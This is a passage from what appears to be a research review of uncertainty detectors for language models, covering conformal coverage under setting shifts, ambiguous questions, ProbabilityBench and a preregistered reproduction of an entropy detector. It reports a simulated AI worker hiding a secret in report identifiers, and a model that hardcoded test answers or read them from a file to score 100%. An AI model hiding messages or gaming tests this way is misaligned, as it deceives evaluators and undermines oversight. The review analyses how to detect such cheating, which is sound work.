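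Confounders explain much of the gap in miss rate between derailed traces and near misses. For the 8B model, the miss rate was 35 percentage points higher for derailed traces, but the gap fell to 12.5 points after Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for initial chance of success, trace length, answer position and problem difficulty. For the 4B model, it fell from 22 points to 3.7. The researchers had decided in advance to require an adjusted gap of at least 8 points, so the result passed for the 8B model and failed for the 4B model.

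Splitting the data by trace instead of by problem would have changed this verdict. When Subhnil and colleagues tried it, 97.6% of the test traces belonged to a problem that also appeared in training. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but the adjusted gap at 4B rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points, enough to pass. Leakage can thus distort a secondary result even when the main score barely changes.

This probe has a blind spot, but the activations may still contain the information it misses. A second probe, trained on the share of continuations that succeeded, used the same layers and reversed the order, giving the derailed trace the higher confidence in only 40% of the pairs at 8B and 36% at 4B. The two probes also differed in attention mask (which steps of the trace each could use), step weighting and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause. It is also unknown whether the text baseline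 has the same blind spot, because nobody measured its miss rates by type.

A third test shows the limits of a fixed margin. A classifier had to distinguish capability gaps from derailed traces using transcoder features, an expanded version of the activations. It beat the best of twelve baselines by 0.055 at 8B and 0.049 at 4B, so the 8B result passed the 0.05 rule and the 4B result failed. But the uncertainty intervals at both sizes included 0.05, so the two outcomes are not evidence that the models differ. The rule was still useful because it stopped anyone from choosing the standard after seeing these numbers.

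### A rule that knows only the length of the trace

The last task was to find the step at which a trace derailed. This would be useful because the model could then restart from just before it. Derailment tends to happen late, with a median position 70% of the way through the trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. Subhnil and colleagues therefore used a baseline, the length rule, that always points to the same relative position. For a trace of L steps it predicts

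step = f · (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number,

where f is a single fraction chosen on other problems. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled one.

At 4B, a probe trained specifically to find the step had hits on 46.3% of 2,289 derailed traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. It did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, but these were not independent tests because they all used the same traces. The 95% interval for the difference, from −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points, allows for a small advantage for this probe but rules out a large one. At 8B, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success at each step. It scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

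Without the length rule as a baseline, the probe's 46% might have been mistaken for evidence that activations reveal where reasoning goes wrong. The probe did more than copy the rule, though. On about a third of the traces, only one of the two scored a hit, split about evenly between them. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a slightly different training method, the margin was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

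Noisy labels may be lowering the probes' scores. The labelled step depends on a small number of random continuations at each cut. Subhnil and colleagues labelled some traces in two separate rounds. Of 815 traces that counted as derailed in the smaller round, 84 had a different type of failure in the larger one. If the labels are inconsistent about whether a trace derailed, they will often be off by a few steps on where it did, and even a perfect probe would miss some of them. The highest score that these labels allow is unknown, but more continuations per cut would raise it and would show whether the probes have information that the present labels are too coarse to capture.

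## Controlled experiments: changed settings and known probabilities

A held-out test measures a detector on one kind of question, with the model running in one way, so it cannot show what happens if the way the model runs later changes. It also gives only one right-or-wrong label per question, which is too little to tell whether the stated probability for that question was accurate. To study these problems, researchers have to change one thing after calibration or build questions whose true probabilities they know.

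### The same model at a different temperature

Companies that run language models often adjust them without retraining, for example by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory or by changing the temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how such changes affect coverage in eight models with at most about 7 billion parameters. They used four tasks with fixed lists of answers: MMLU-Pro, five-option everyday questions in CommonsenseQA, sorting texts into 14 categories in DBPedia-14, and choosing a phone function in MobileActions.

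Doula and Mühlhäuser ran each model in 12 settings, combining three levels of precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per number) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They used split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target and scored each option as 1 minus its probability. For every pair of settings, they chose the threshold in one and measured coverage in the other.

The main comparison tests the models at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, thresholds calibrated at that setting gave a mean coverage of 0.902 across the eight models. Thresholds calibrated at the other eleven settings gave 0.639 with the same questions and trained models. With 2,500 calibration questions, chance changes coverage by less than a percentage point in most runs, so it cannot explain a drop of 26 points.

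The table shows averages over the eight models on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have about 9.5 options on average. The last two columns also average over all four temperatures, still at 4 bits.

| Source of the threshold | Coverage at temperature 0.5 | Options per set | Coverage, four temperatures | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 90% | 7.1 | 90% | 7.1 |
| Other settings, average | 64% | 4.0 | 84% | 6.7 |
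| Other settings, worst | 51% | 2.6 | 72% | 4.9 |
| All settings pooled | 69% | 4.4 | 90% | 7.5 |
| Largest of the 12 thresholds | 92% | 7.5 | 98% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage method | 97% | 8.6 | 99% | 9.2 |

The fall to 64% is an unfavorable case, because 0.5 is the lowest temperature in the experiment and nine of the eleven other settings have higher temperatures. Over all four temperatures, thresholds from other settings gave mean coverage of 84%. At 0.5, mean coverage also fell less on the other tasks, to 83% on CommonsenseQA, 86% on DBPedia-14 and 90% on MobileActions.

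### Why the temperature matters, and in which direction

Arithmetic explains much of the pattern in which changes do harm, although Doula and Mühlhäuser do not offer a theory that predicts it. If each option is a single token, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose four options have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% at temperature 1. These become 49%, 26%, 17% and 8% at temperature 2, and 91%, 7%, 1% and 0.1% at temperature 0.5.

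With a threshold of 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. That threshold might be right at temperature 2, where the set contains three options. At temperature 0.5, the options stay in the same order but only the first reaches 15%, so the set misses the right answer whenever it is the second or third.

For a very accurate model, the risk is the opposite. Suppose there are two labels, and the right one has a probability of 98% at temperature 0.5 but only 73% at temperature 2. If the model is right often enough, calibration at temperature 0.5 may set a threshold that admits only labels with a probability of at least 95%. At temperature 2, no label reaches that threshold, so the set is empty.

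Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14 is an example. At a temperature of 0.5, thresholds from other settings gave an average coverage of 94.6%, above the target. But the worst-case coverage averaged only 22.0% across the four temperatures. It was 88.1% at 0.5, so it must have been close to zero at the other three, with almost every set empty. Testing only at 0.5, the lowest temperature, would have made the model look robust.

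The audit is less informative about precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser write that changing either precision or temperature alone is enough to cause the problem. But in the experiments meant to separate the two, they held only the setting in use fixed, and the thresholds still came from settings that differed in both precision and temperature. Isolating precision would require comparing pairs of settings with the same temperature, which their summary figures do not do.

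These results are consistent with the coverage theorem, which assumes exchangeable scores, because scores from two different settings generally are not exchangeable. In the most extreme case, if every calibration score were 0 and every new score were 1, coverage would be zero whatever the target. Where the settings matched, coverage was close to 90%, as the theorem implies. The audit does contradict something people might infer from the theorem, that sets calibrated in one setting will keep their coverage in another.

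### What a conservative threshold costs

The simplest fix is to calibrate separately in every setting and use the largest threshold. A larger threshold can only add options to a set, so coverage is at least 90% in each setting used for calibration. The guarantee does not extend to other settings, such as 3-bit precision.

On MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5, this restored coverage with only a small increase in set size, from 7.1 to 7.5 options, because low temperatures already need large thresholds there. Across all four temperatures, the sets grew to 8.9 of about 9.5 options, too large to be much use. On CommonsenseQA, they nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.8 of five options. Even the matched sets on MMLU-Pro excluded only about a quarter of the options, so the sets from these small models provided little useful information even without this growth.

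Doula and Mühlhäuser's two-stage method is meant to avoid using the largest threshold for every question. It uses the sizes of the sets that the 12 thresholds would produce to estimate which settings are plausible, then takes the largest threshold among those settings. It allows a 5% chance of leaving out the true setting and a 5% chance of missing the right answer with the true setting's threshold, which add up to the 10% limit. The stricter threshold needed for the second 5% limit made the sets even larger, at 9.2 options over the four temperatures.

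Pooling the calibration data from all settings gives a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds on average over a fixed mixture of settings. Pooled thresholds gave 90% coverage averaged over the four temperatures but 69% at temperature 0.5. That is enough for a user whose requests follow the same mixture, but not for one who always uses 0.5.

The results may not carry over to long traces. One of the eight models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, is a reasoning model, but the experiment measured the probabilities of the listed answers directly, without letting it write a trace first. In that setup, temperature only sharpens or flattens a fixed set of probabilities. When a model writes thousands of tokens, temperature affects which tokens it picks, and a small rounding difference can change an early token and everything after it.

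The model may then reach a different answer. The right option in a multiple-choice question stays the same, but for a detector that judges the model's own answer, the correctness label can change along with the score. The effect on coverage or error rates could therefore be larger or smaller than in the audit. Measuring it would require new traces and new labels in every setting.

### Questions with several right answers, or no clear one

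A detector can also face a kind of question it wasn't built for. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 triplets of related questions. GPT-5 rewrote the questions from an existing dataset, and people checked them. In each triplet, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts two answers. The single-answer version might ask which faction fought for Charles I, and the ambiguous version might ask which faction fought for "him".

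These differences cause opposite errors. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name a desert animal and answers "camel" four times, "fennec fox" three times and "scorpion" three times. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is 1.09, higher than the 0.90 in the earlier multiplication example, where four answers in ten were wrong. Token probability has the same problem. If a model divides its probability equally among eight valid answers, each gets 12.5%, which could be mistaken for uncertainty about which answers are correct.

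Ambiguity has the reverse effect if the model silently picks one meaning and sticks to it. Ten attempts can then agree completely, although the user may have meant something else. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked for clarification. For Gemma-3-12B, uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on ordinary questions the model got wrong.

They compared 16 detectors on five models with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one removes the least confident answers first and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

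PRR = (A for the detector − A for random removal) / (A for perfect removal − A for random removal).

A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The curves stop once 75% of the answers have been removed. The table gives averages over the five models. Semantic density, like semantic entropy, combines token probabilities with a comparison of meanings.

| Detector | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three kinds |
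|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 detectors got worse when questions had several right answers, and also when ambiguous questions were mixed with single-answer ones. The two detectors that did best on ordinary questions declined the most. The average result for stated confidence hides large differences between models. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1, but its performance dropped sharply for Llama-3.3-70B.

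An answer to an ambiguous question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, so nearly all answers to these questions were marked wrong, even though a user who meant the interpretation the model chose would disagree. The figures in the last two columns therefore measure how well detectors notice that a question needs clarifying, as well as how well they find false answers.

According to Goloburda and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty*, by Tim Tomov and co-authors, had already reported that uncertainty methods can fall to near-random performance when the uncertainty comes from the question and more knowledge would not remove it. Goloburda and colleagues say each source of uncertainty calls for a different response. A model that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or decline to answer. If several answers are valid, it can give any of them, and if the question is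 unclear, it should ask. A user cannot tell from a single score which response is needed. Recalibration cannot fix this, since the same score may need to go up for one kind of question and down for another.

They did not test reasoning models. A reasoning model might identify a question as unclear during its trace, or it might adopt one meaning early and build a long, consistent argument on it.

### A case with a known probability

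Dai and colleagues obtain true probabilities in ProbabilityBench by writing the rules that generate the outcomes. They built three simulated worlds, which concern peer review, loan defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a program draws all the facts of a case at random, and a fixed rule determines the outcome from them. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The true probability for a memo is

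P(outcome is yes | memo) = (total probability of the fact patterns that give this memo and a yes) / (total probability of all fact patterns that give this memo).

A fixed template turns the visible facts into text. The wording depends only on those facts, so it adds no information about the hidden ones, and a program can recover every visible fact from the text. The probability given the text is therefore the same as the probability given the visible facts.

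In the leaking world, a worker files reports under an identifier of 16 random letters. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. In half of cases, the worker hides it in the identifier at a position that depends on the type of report, which is the 13th letter for an error report. One memo describes an error report with the identifier bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt and narrows the secret to the eight letters from a to h. The 13th letter is h, which is consistent with a leak.

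If the worker hid the secret, the chance that this letter would be h is 1/8. If not, the letter is random and the chance is 1/26. Both cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the worker hid the secret is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + 8) = 0.765.

If the 13th letter had been outside the range, the probability would be zero. The rule about positions is not in the memo, so a model has to infer it from example memos and their outcomes.

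### Measuring the error in each probability

Once the true probability p is known, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a stated probability q is from it:

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)].

The KL divergence is zero only if q = p. For the memo above, it is 0.148 for a model's estimate of 50% and 0.076 for an estimate of 90%. The benchmark averages the KL divergence over all memos.

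KL equals the expected log loss of the stated probability minus that of the true one. Log loss on a single label is much less reliable. If the worker did hide the secret, an overconfident statement of 90% has a log loss of 0.105, which is better than the 0.268 for the true probability of 76.5%. Under KL, the true probability correctly scores better. KL also needs no label and excludes the uncertainty that no model could remove.

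Unlike ordinary calibration tests, KL penalises a constant forecast. In the leaking world, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its average KL is 0.353 when memos reveal an eight-letter range or the two letters left over at the end of the alphabet. This equals the amount of information the memo gives about the outcome, none of which the constant forecast uses.

In the peer-review world, 24.1% of submissions succeed. Ignoring the memo and always stating that rate would give a KL of about 0.36 at the middle level of difficulty, based on the published entropies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium reasoning effort, had a KL of 0.199 without any examples. With 50 labelled examples, its KL rose to 0.411, worse than always stating the base rate. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability directly instead of writing text, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the same examples.

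In a comparison of 16 models with 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Most tests of detectors lack models this recent. However, the benchmark asks for the probability of an event, while a detector has to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. KL also combines two kinds of failure. A model that has not inferred the rule about positions and reports 50% is accurately expressing its uncertainty, but it gets the same KL as a model that has inferred the rule and still reports 50%.

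### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can also use known probabilities to test the statistics they apply to real data. Multicalibration requires a detector to be calibrated within every group on a list, such as papers of one type or companies in one sector. The measure that Dai and colleagues examined sorts cases by group and stated probability, computes the average gap between outcome and stated probability in each combination, and weights that gap by how common the combination is. The final score is the largest of these weighted gaps.

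This error is exactly zero for the true probabilities, but when Dai and colleagues estimated it from labels, it was above zero at every sample size they tried, in both worlds where they computed it. Like ECE, the measure counts every chance deviation as an error, and here it also takes the largest of several hundred gaps. If 100 of 1,000 cases fall into one combination and each has a true probability of 50%, chance alone typically moves the weighted gap by about 0.005. A positive estimate is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless it is larger than a perfect forecaster would get on the same amount of data. The measure can still separate good forecasts from bad ones, since always stating the base rate scored much worse than a simple statistical model.

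Collecting several labels per case is of limited help, because cases with the same true probability can still get different labels. If every case in a group has a true probability of 50% and gets two labels, about a quarter of the cases will get two "yes" labels and another quarter will get two "no" labels.

The lowest achievable error rate is also hard to estimate. Dai and colleagues tested two standard methods that estimate it by comparing similar cases. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimates were often too high. A researcher relying on them could wrongly conclude that a model had reached the limit.

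### Perfect scores from looked-up answers

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna used 50 labelled examples to write programs that predict the outcomes. In one condition, it also had a file with the 500 test memos and their outcomes, and was told to maximise accuracy on them. Dai and colleagues measured each program's realised accuracy, which is the share of its predictions that were correct, and its expected accuracy, which is the average true probability that each prediction would be right. No program can have a higher expected accuracy than the best possible predictor.

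| Program | Realised accuracy | Expected accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking world, no test answers | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Leaking world, eleven test answers stored in the program | 100% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Loan defaults, answers read from the file | 100% | 96.1% | 97.5% |

The first program used the rule about positions and was as good as any program could be, but it scored lowest of the three on the test. The second used the same rule but added eleven exceptions for cases where the letter matched the secret by accident. It contained the identifiers of these cases so that it could answer "no" for them.

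The memos in this version reveal the secret letter, so when there is a match, the probability that the worker hid it is 26/27. Answering "no" lowers the expected score for that memo from 26/27 to 1/27. Eleven such answers among 500 lower the overall expected score by 11 × (25/27) / 500, or 2.0 percentage points, which is the gap between 98.2% and 96.2%. Without the test answers, even the best possible predictor would get all 500 right only about once in 10,000 tries.

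Removing the answer file is a less reliable check. It changed 81 of the loan program's predictions and reduced its accuracy to 83.8%, but it changed nothing for the program with stored exceptions because the answers were already in the code.

A realised accuracy well above the maximum, together with an expected accuracy below it, suggests cheating. The low expected accuracy alone does not prove it, because an imperfect program that does not cheat also falls short. On ordinary benchmarks nobody knows the maximum, so a detector that had memorised test answers could look excellent.

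### From simulated to real use

None of these three experiments followed a detector in real use. Doula and Mühlhäuser simulated deployment by running benchmark questions in a second setting, and the other experiments used questions written for research. In real use, people choose their own questions, the company that runs the model may change its settings, and most answers are never labeled correct or incorrect.

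Existing labels can also mislead. If a bank's staff check only the answers rejected as doubtful, their corrections show how often those answers were wrong but give no direct information about errors among the accepted answers. To measure those errors, the bank would also have to check a random sample of accepted answers.

A small sample detects only large changes. Suppose 5% of accepted answers are normally wrong, and the bank checks 100 accepted answers each month and raises an alarm if at least ten are wrong. It would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the true error rate doubled to 10%, it would raise an alarm in only 55% of months.

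Some warning signs, such as a change in set size, can be detected without labelled answers. On MMLU-Pro, the change of setting reduced the average set from 7.1 options to 4.0. Easier questions could also make the sets smaller, so a change in size is a reason to check labelled answers but does not show that coverage has fallen.

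## A preregistered reproduction of an entropy detector

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (March 2026), Zhao proposed a heuristic detector that tracks how a model's uncertainty about its answer changes along a trace. That September, another researcher published an independent, preregistered reproduction. The researcher had fixed the hypotheses, analysis and success criteria in a dated record before collecting the data. Part of Zhao's claim held up, part failed outside the conditions of the first test, and the preregistered plan contained mistakes.

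### Entropy after every step

Zhao's method has four steps:

1. Let the model write one trace and split it into steps.
2. After each step, sample five short completions that continue from the text so far, and read the final answer from each.
3. Compute the semantic entropy of the five answers, which is zero if they all agree.
4. Accept the trace's answer if entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

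The detector thus measures entropy repeatedly within one trace instead of once across separate attempts. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in four steps:

| After step | Answers of the five completions | Entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 twice; 418, 398 and 428 once each | 1.33 | |
| 2 | 408 three times, 418 twice | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 408 three times; 418 and 398 once each | 0.95 | +0.28 |
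| 4 | 408 five times | 0 | −0.95 |

The value after step 2, for example, is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. This trace fails the no-rise rule because its entropy rises at step 3, although its answer is right and its entropy fell by 1.33 in total. A trace with entropies of 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 passes, although its total fall is only 0.17. Zhao uses "shape" for whether the entropy ever rises and "magnitude" for the total fall, and claims that, of the two, only shape predicts whether the answer is right.

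Zhao describes a passing trace as one whose entropy decreases at every step, but the rule also accepts entropy that stays the same. If a model is asked how many days February 1900 had and answers "29" in every completion, entropy is zero throughout and the wrong answer passes.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the completions favour. If four of the five give 408 after one step and four give 418 after the next, the entropy is 0.50 both times. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) prove that an entropy trajectory cannot identify such a switch. In experiments with 16 open models, they found that traces with similar entropy trajectories could differ considerably in how support moved between answers.

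Five completions give only a rough estimate of entropy. Suppose the model's true probabilities are 60% for one answer and 40% for another after every step. Chance alone will then make the measured entropy rise from one measurement to the next 27% of the time. A trace with five measurements would pass 17% of the time, and one with nine would pass only 2% of the time. The rule is therefore harder to pass for longer traces. Flat stretches like this do seem to occur, since *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy tends to stay high at first, drop sharply and then stay low.

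### The original results

Zhao's main result comes from a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to reason in steps. Of the 300 traces, 221 passed the rule, and 68.8% of these had the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the 79 that failed. The 95% interval for this gap of 21.9 percentage points runs from 9.5 to 34.3. Zhao also ran several follow-ups, some of them with other random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices:

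| Run | Problems | Accuracy, traces that pass | Accuracy, traces that fail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pilot | 300 | 68.8% | 46.8% | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, three other seeds | 300 each | | | 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 |
| GSM8K, full test set | 1,319 | 93.2% | 81.7% | 11.5 |
| MATH, easier problems | 200 | 66.4% | 58.3% | 8.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 63.7% | 30.4% | 33.3 |
| GSM8K with Mistral-7B | 300 | 72.3% | 37.6% | 34.7 |

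The gap is positive in every run, but the pilot's is the largest of the five that Zhao reports for Qwen on GSM8K. The pilot's overall accuracy was also unusually low, at 63.0%. In the full run, even the traces that failed the rule were right 81.7% of the time. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never fall that far short, so something else about the pilot must have been different. Zhao notes that accuracy was also higher with the other seeds but does not explain why. The 21.9-point figure that leads the abstract is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on GSM8K.

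The evidence about magnitude comes only from the pilot. The rank correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness was −0.06, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 a perfect one. With 300 problems, the uncertainty is about ±0.11, so the result rules out a strong association but not a weak one. In a more detailed analysis, accuracy was 68.8% for traces with no rises in entropy, 50.8% for those with one and 28.6% for those with two, though only 14 traces had exactly two. Among traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise had almost no correlation with correctness.

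Accuracy was 63.0% on all answers and 68.8% on the 73.7% that the rule accepted. Of the 79 answers it rejected, 37 were right. (Zhao gives this count as 42, which is the number of wrong ones.) At the same acceptance rate, accuracy was 65.2% when preferring traces with low entropy at the final step and 65.6% when preferring short traces. When Zhao averaged the error rate over a range of acceptance rates, the rule scored 0.311, about the same as length (0.310) and final-step entropy (0.313), where lower is better.

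Agreement among complete attempts was also competitive. Ranking problems by how many of three attempts agreed gave 70.6% accuracy at that acceptance rate and used about 831 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 1,500 for Zhao's method. Zhao acknowledges that the method is not the best on every measure but argues that it also shows where in a trace the uncertainty rose.

Zhao's robustness check on the tolerance could hardly have failed, because the entropy of five answers can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart. As long as all five answers are readable, no tolerance up to 0.10 can change whether a trace passes. Zhao found the same gap for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 and takes this as a sign that the choice of 0.01 is not critical. The reproduction has the same limitation, since even with some unreadable answers, only 1.9% of the 9,487 rises it recorded were 0.10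 or smaller.

### Five hypotheses fixed in advance

The reproduction used the complete GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems) test sets. The main model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reproduction also used two other ordinary models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to test whether the results generalise, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Zhao had not tested this kind of reasoning model.

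Zhao's code and outputs were not available, so the second researcher rebuilt the method from its description. The reproduction differs from the original in seven documented ways. For example, it generated traces at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.1, with a limit of 600 tokens instead of 512, and used a different rule to split them into steps.

The second researcher registered the plan at the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research records, before any confirmatory run. It contained five hypotheses:

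| Hypothesis | What it measures | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| H1, shape | Accuracy of traces that pass the rule minus accuracy of those that fail, main model | 95% interval above zero on both benchmarks |
| H2, magnitude | Rank correlation between total fall in entropy and correctness | Between −0.10 and 0.10, and substantially weaker than the shape effect |
| H3, number of rises | Rank correlation between number of rises and correctness | Below zero, with an interval that excludes zero |
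| H4, reasoning model | Gap for the reasoning model compared with the average gap for the ordinary models | None; estimate only |
| H5, learned filter | Reduction in the error rate among accepted answers when a trained filter replaces the no-rise rule at the same acceptance rate | Interval above zero on test problems |

H2 predicts that an effect is absent, so it needs an explicit limit. Without one, a small study could confirm it just by failing to find a significant correlation. The limit of 0.10 is clear, but the plan does not define how much weaker counts as "substantially" weaker. Results for Mistral and Llama were secondary under H1 to H3.

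### Results of the registered tests

The table gives the results for shape and magnitude:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy gap in points | Correlation of total fall with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, main model | GSM8K | +9.6 | −0.018 |
| Qwen, main model | MATH-500 | +27.5 | +0.414 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | +20.7 | +0.030 |
| Mistral | MATH-500 | +7.5 | +0.163 |
| Llama | GSM8K | +21.9 | +0.126 |
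| Llama | MATH-500 | +21.9 | +0.370 |
| Reasoning model | GSM8K | Too few traces pass | +0.459 |
| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Too few traces pass | +0.379 |

H1 passed. Both gaps on the main model were clearly above zero and close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points in Zhao's full runs, despite the changes in procedure. The secondary results for Mistral and Llama also supported H1. This is good evidence that traces without a rise in entropy are more often right.

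Despite this gap, the rule is not a practical detector. On MATH-500, only 73 of the main model's 499 usable traces passed, and 54 of those had the right answer. Someone who accepted only these answers would have to review the other 85% of the traces, including about 200 with right answers, and about a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

H2 had mixed results. On GSM8K, the main model's correlation was −0.018, with an interval from −0.074 to +0.038, which is within the limit. On MATH-500, the correlation was four times the limit. Of the six combinations of ordinary model and benchmark, only Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K met the criterion. Zhao's finding about magnitude therefore reproduces in the one setting where Zhao measured it, but the general claim that magnitude does not predict correctness is false. *ERR+* (2026) also links larger falls in entropy to right answers on AIME 2024,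 though it measures next-token entropy instead of the entropy of the final answer.

H3 passed on the main model, and the correlation was also negative for every other combination, ranging from −0.108 to −0.338. For the main model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88.8% with no rises to 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. These correlations are modest, but counting rises worked in settings where almost no trace passed the all-or-nothing rule.

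H4 was meant to be the main new contribution, but it produced no usable estimate. Only 17 of the reasoning model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and three of its 500 MATH-500 traces passed the rule, about 1% in all. The planned comparison gave +31.6 points on one benchmark and −9.0 on the other, and the second researcher reports neither as an effect. The plan had not predicted a direction, which reduced the temptation to present one of these numbers as a success.

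The low pass rate is not surprising, because estimates from five completions are noisy. Most of the reasoning model's trajectories had close to the maximum of nine measurements, and the earlier calculation gives a 2% pass rate for nine measurements when uncertainty is constant. A rule that allows no rises may therefore be unsuitable for long traces, even if entropy contains useful information about them. The study tested only one reasoning model, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

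H5 passed only after a change to the analysis. With that change, the trained filter reduced the main model's error rate among accepted answers by 1.4 points on GSM8K (interval 0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points on MATH-500 (2.7 to 31.3). The MATH-500 improvement involves very few answers. The no-rise rule accepted 22 of the 200 test traces, six of them wrong, so 15.5 points correspond to between three and four fewer wrong answers.

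### Exploratory comparisons with simpler scores

The plan did not include a comparison between the no-rise rule and simpler scores. The second researcher added one afterwards, using AUROC:

| Model and benchmark | No-rise rule | Number of rises | Final-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
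| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| Reasoning model, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| Reasoning model, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

Final-step entropy ranked answers better than the no-rise rule in all eight combinations. It needs only the last five completions, so if the result holds, most of the sampling in Zhao's method is unnecessary for ranking answers.

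The comparison with the rule is somewhat unfair, because a score with only two values leaves many ties. Its AUROC is

½ + ½ · (share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass).

Only 17 of the reasoning model's traces pass on GSM8K, so this value cannot exceed 0.52 there even if all 17 are correct. The number of rises is a better comparison because it takes more values, but final-step entropy still outperformed it in seven of the eight combinations.

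Zhao's measure, the average error rate over a range of acceptance rates, gives a slightly weaker result. Final-step entropy beat the no-rise rule in seven combinations over the full range and in six when the range stopped at 73.7%. Zhao does not say which range the original study used. With both ranges, the no-rise rule did better for Qwen on GSM8K, the combination closest to that study, so the new results do not contradict Zhao's comparison there.

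Final-step entropy also explains why the size of the total fall in entropy matters in some settings. The total fall is the first entropy minus the last, so if a low final value predicts correctness, a large fall tends to as well, unless differences in the starting value hide the relationship. The correlation between total fall and correctness was strongest in the combinations where final-step entropy worked best.

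Zhao's secondary finding that the size of the largest entropy rise adds little held up, with correlations between −0.144 and +0.028 among traces that had at least one rise. Zhao had also reported that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap with 60% of the compute, but in the reproduction they recovered only 50% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500 for the main model. According to the reproduction's text, no combination reached 76%, although its own table lists 85% for Mistral on GSM8K. Mistral's GSM8K trajectories had a median of only three measurements, so for many of them the first two changes were the whole trajectory.

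### Departures from the plan

The public plan lets readers see where the analysis departed from it. For example, the code omitted the planned correction for testing several hypotheses. The plan called for the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on. The second researcher applied the correction later, and all four results remained significant because the largest p-value was 0.000009.

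The plan did not say whether H3 counted as one test or as one for each benchmark, and an earlier version of the paper applied the correction to a different set of 16 tests. If the p-values had been closer to 0.05, the omission could have let someone choose a set after seeing the results so that a borderline test passed.

The change to H5 is more serious because it reversed the verdict. The plan required the filter and the no-rise rule to have the same acceptance rate. But many traces had the same predicted probability of being right, and the original code accepted all tied traces together. For the main model on GSM8K, the filter accepted 87.3% of the traces and the rule accepted 59.3%. With the original code, the intervals for both benchmarks included zero, so H5 failed.

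The second researcher then rescored the stored data, accepting exactly as many traces as the rule did, breaking ties at random and averaging the results over 100 draws. This follows the registered plan more closely than the original code did, and random tie-breaking cannot favour right answers. But the tie rule was added after the failed result and changed it to a success, so the support for H5 is weaker than for H1 or H3.

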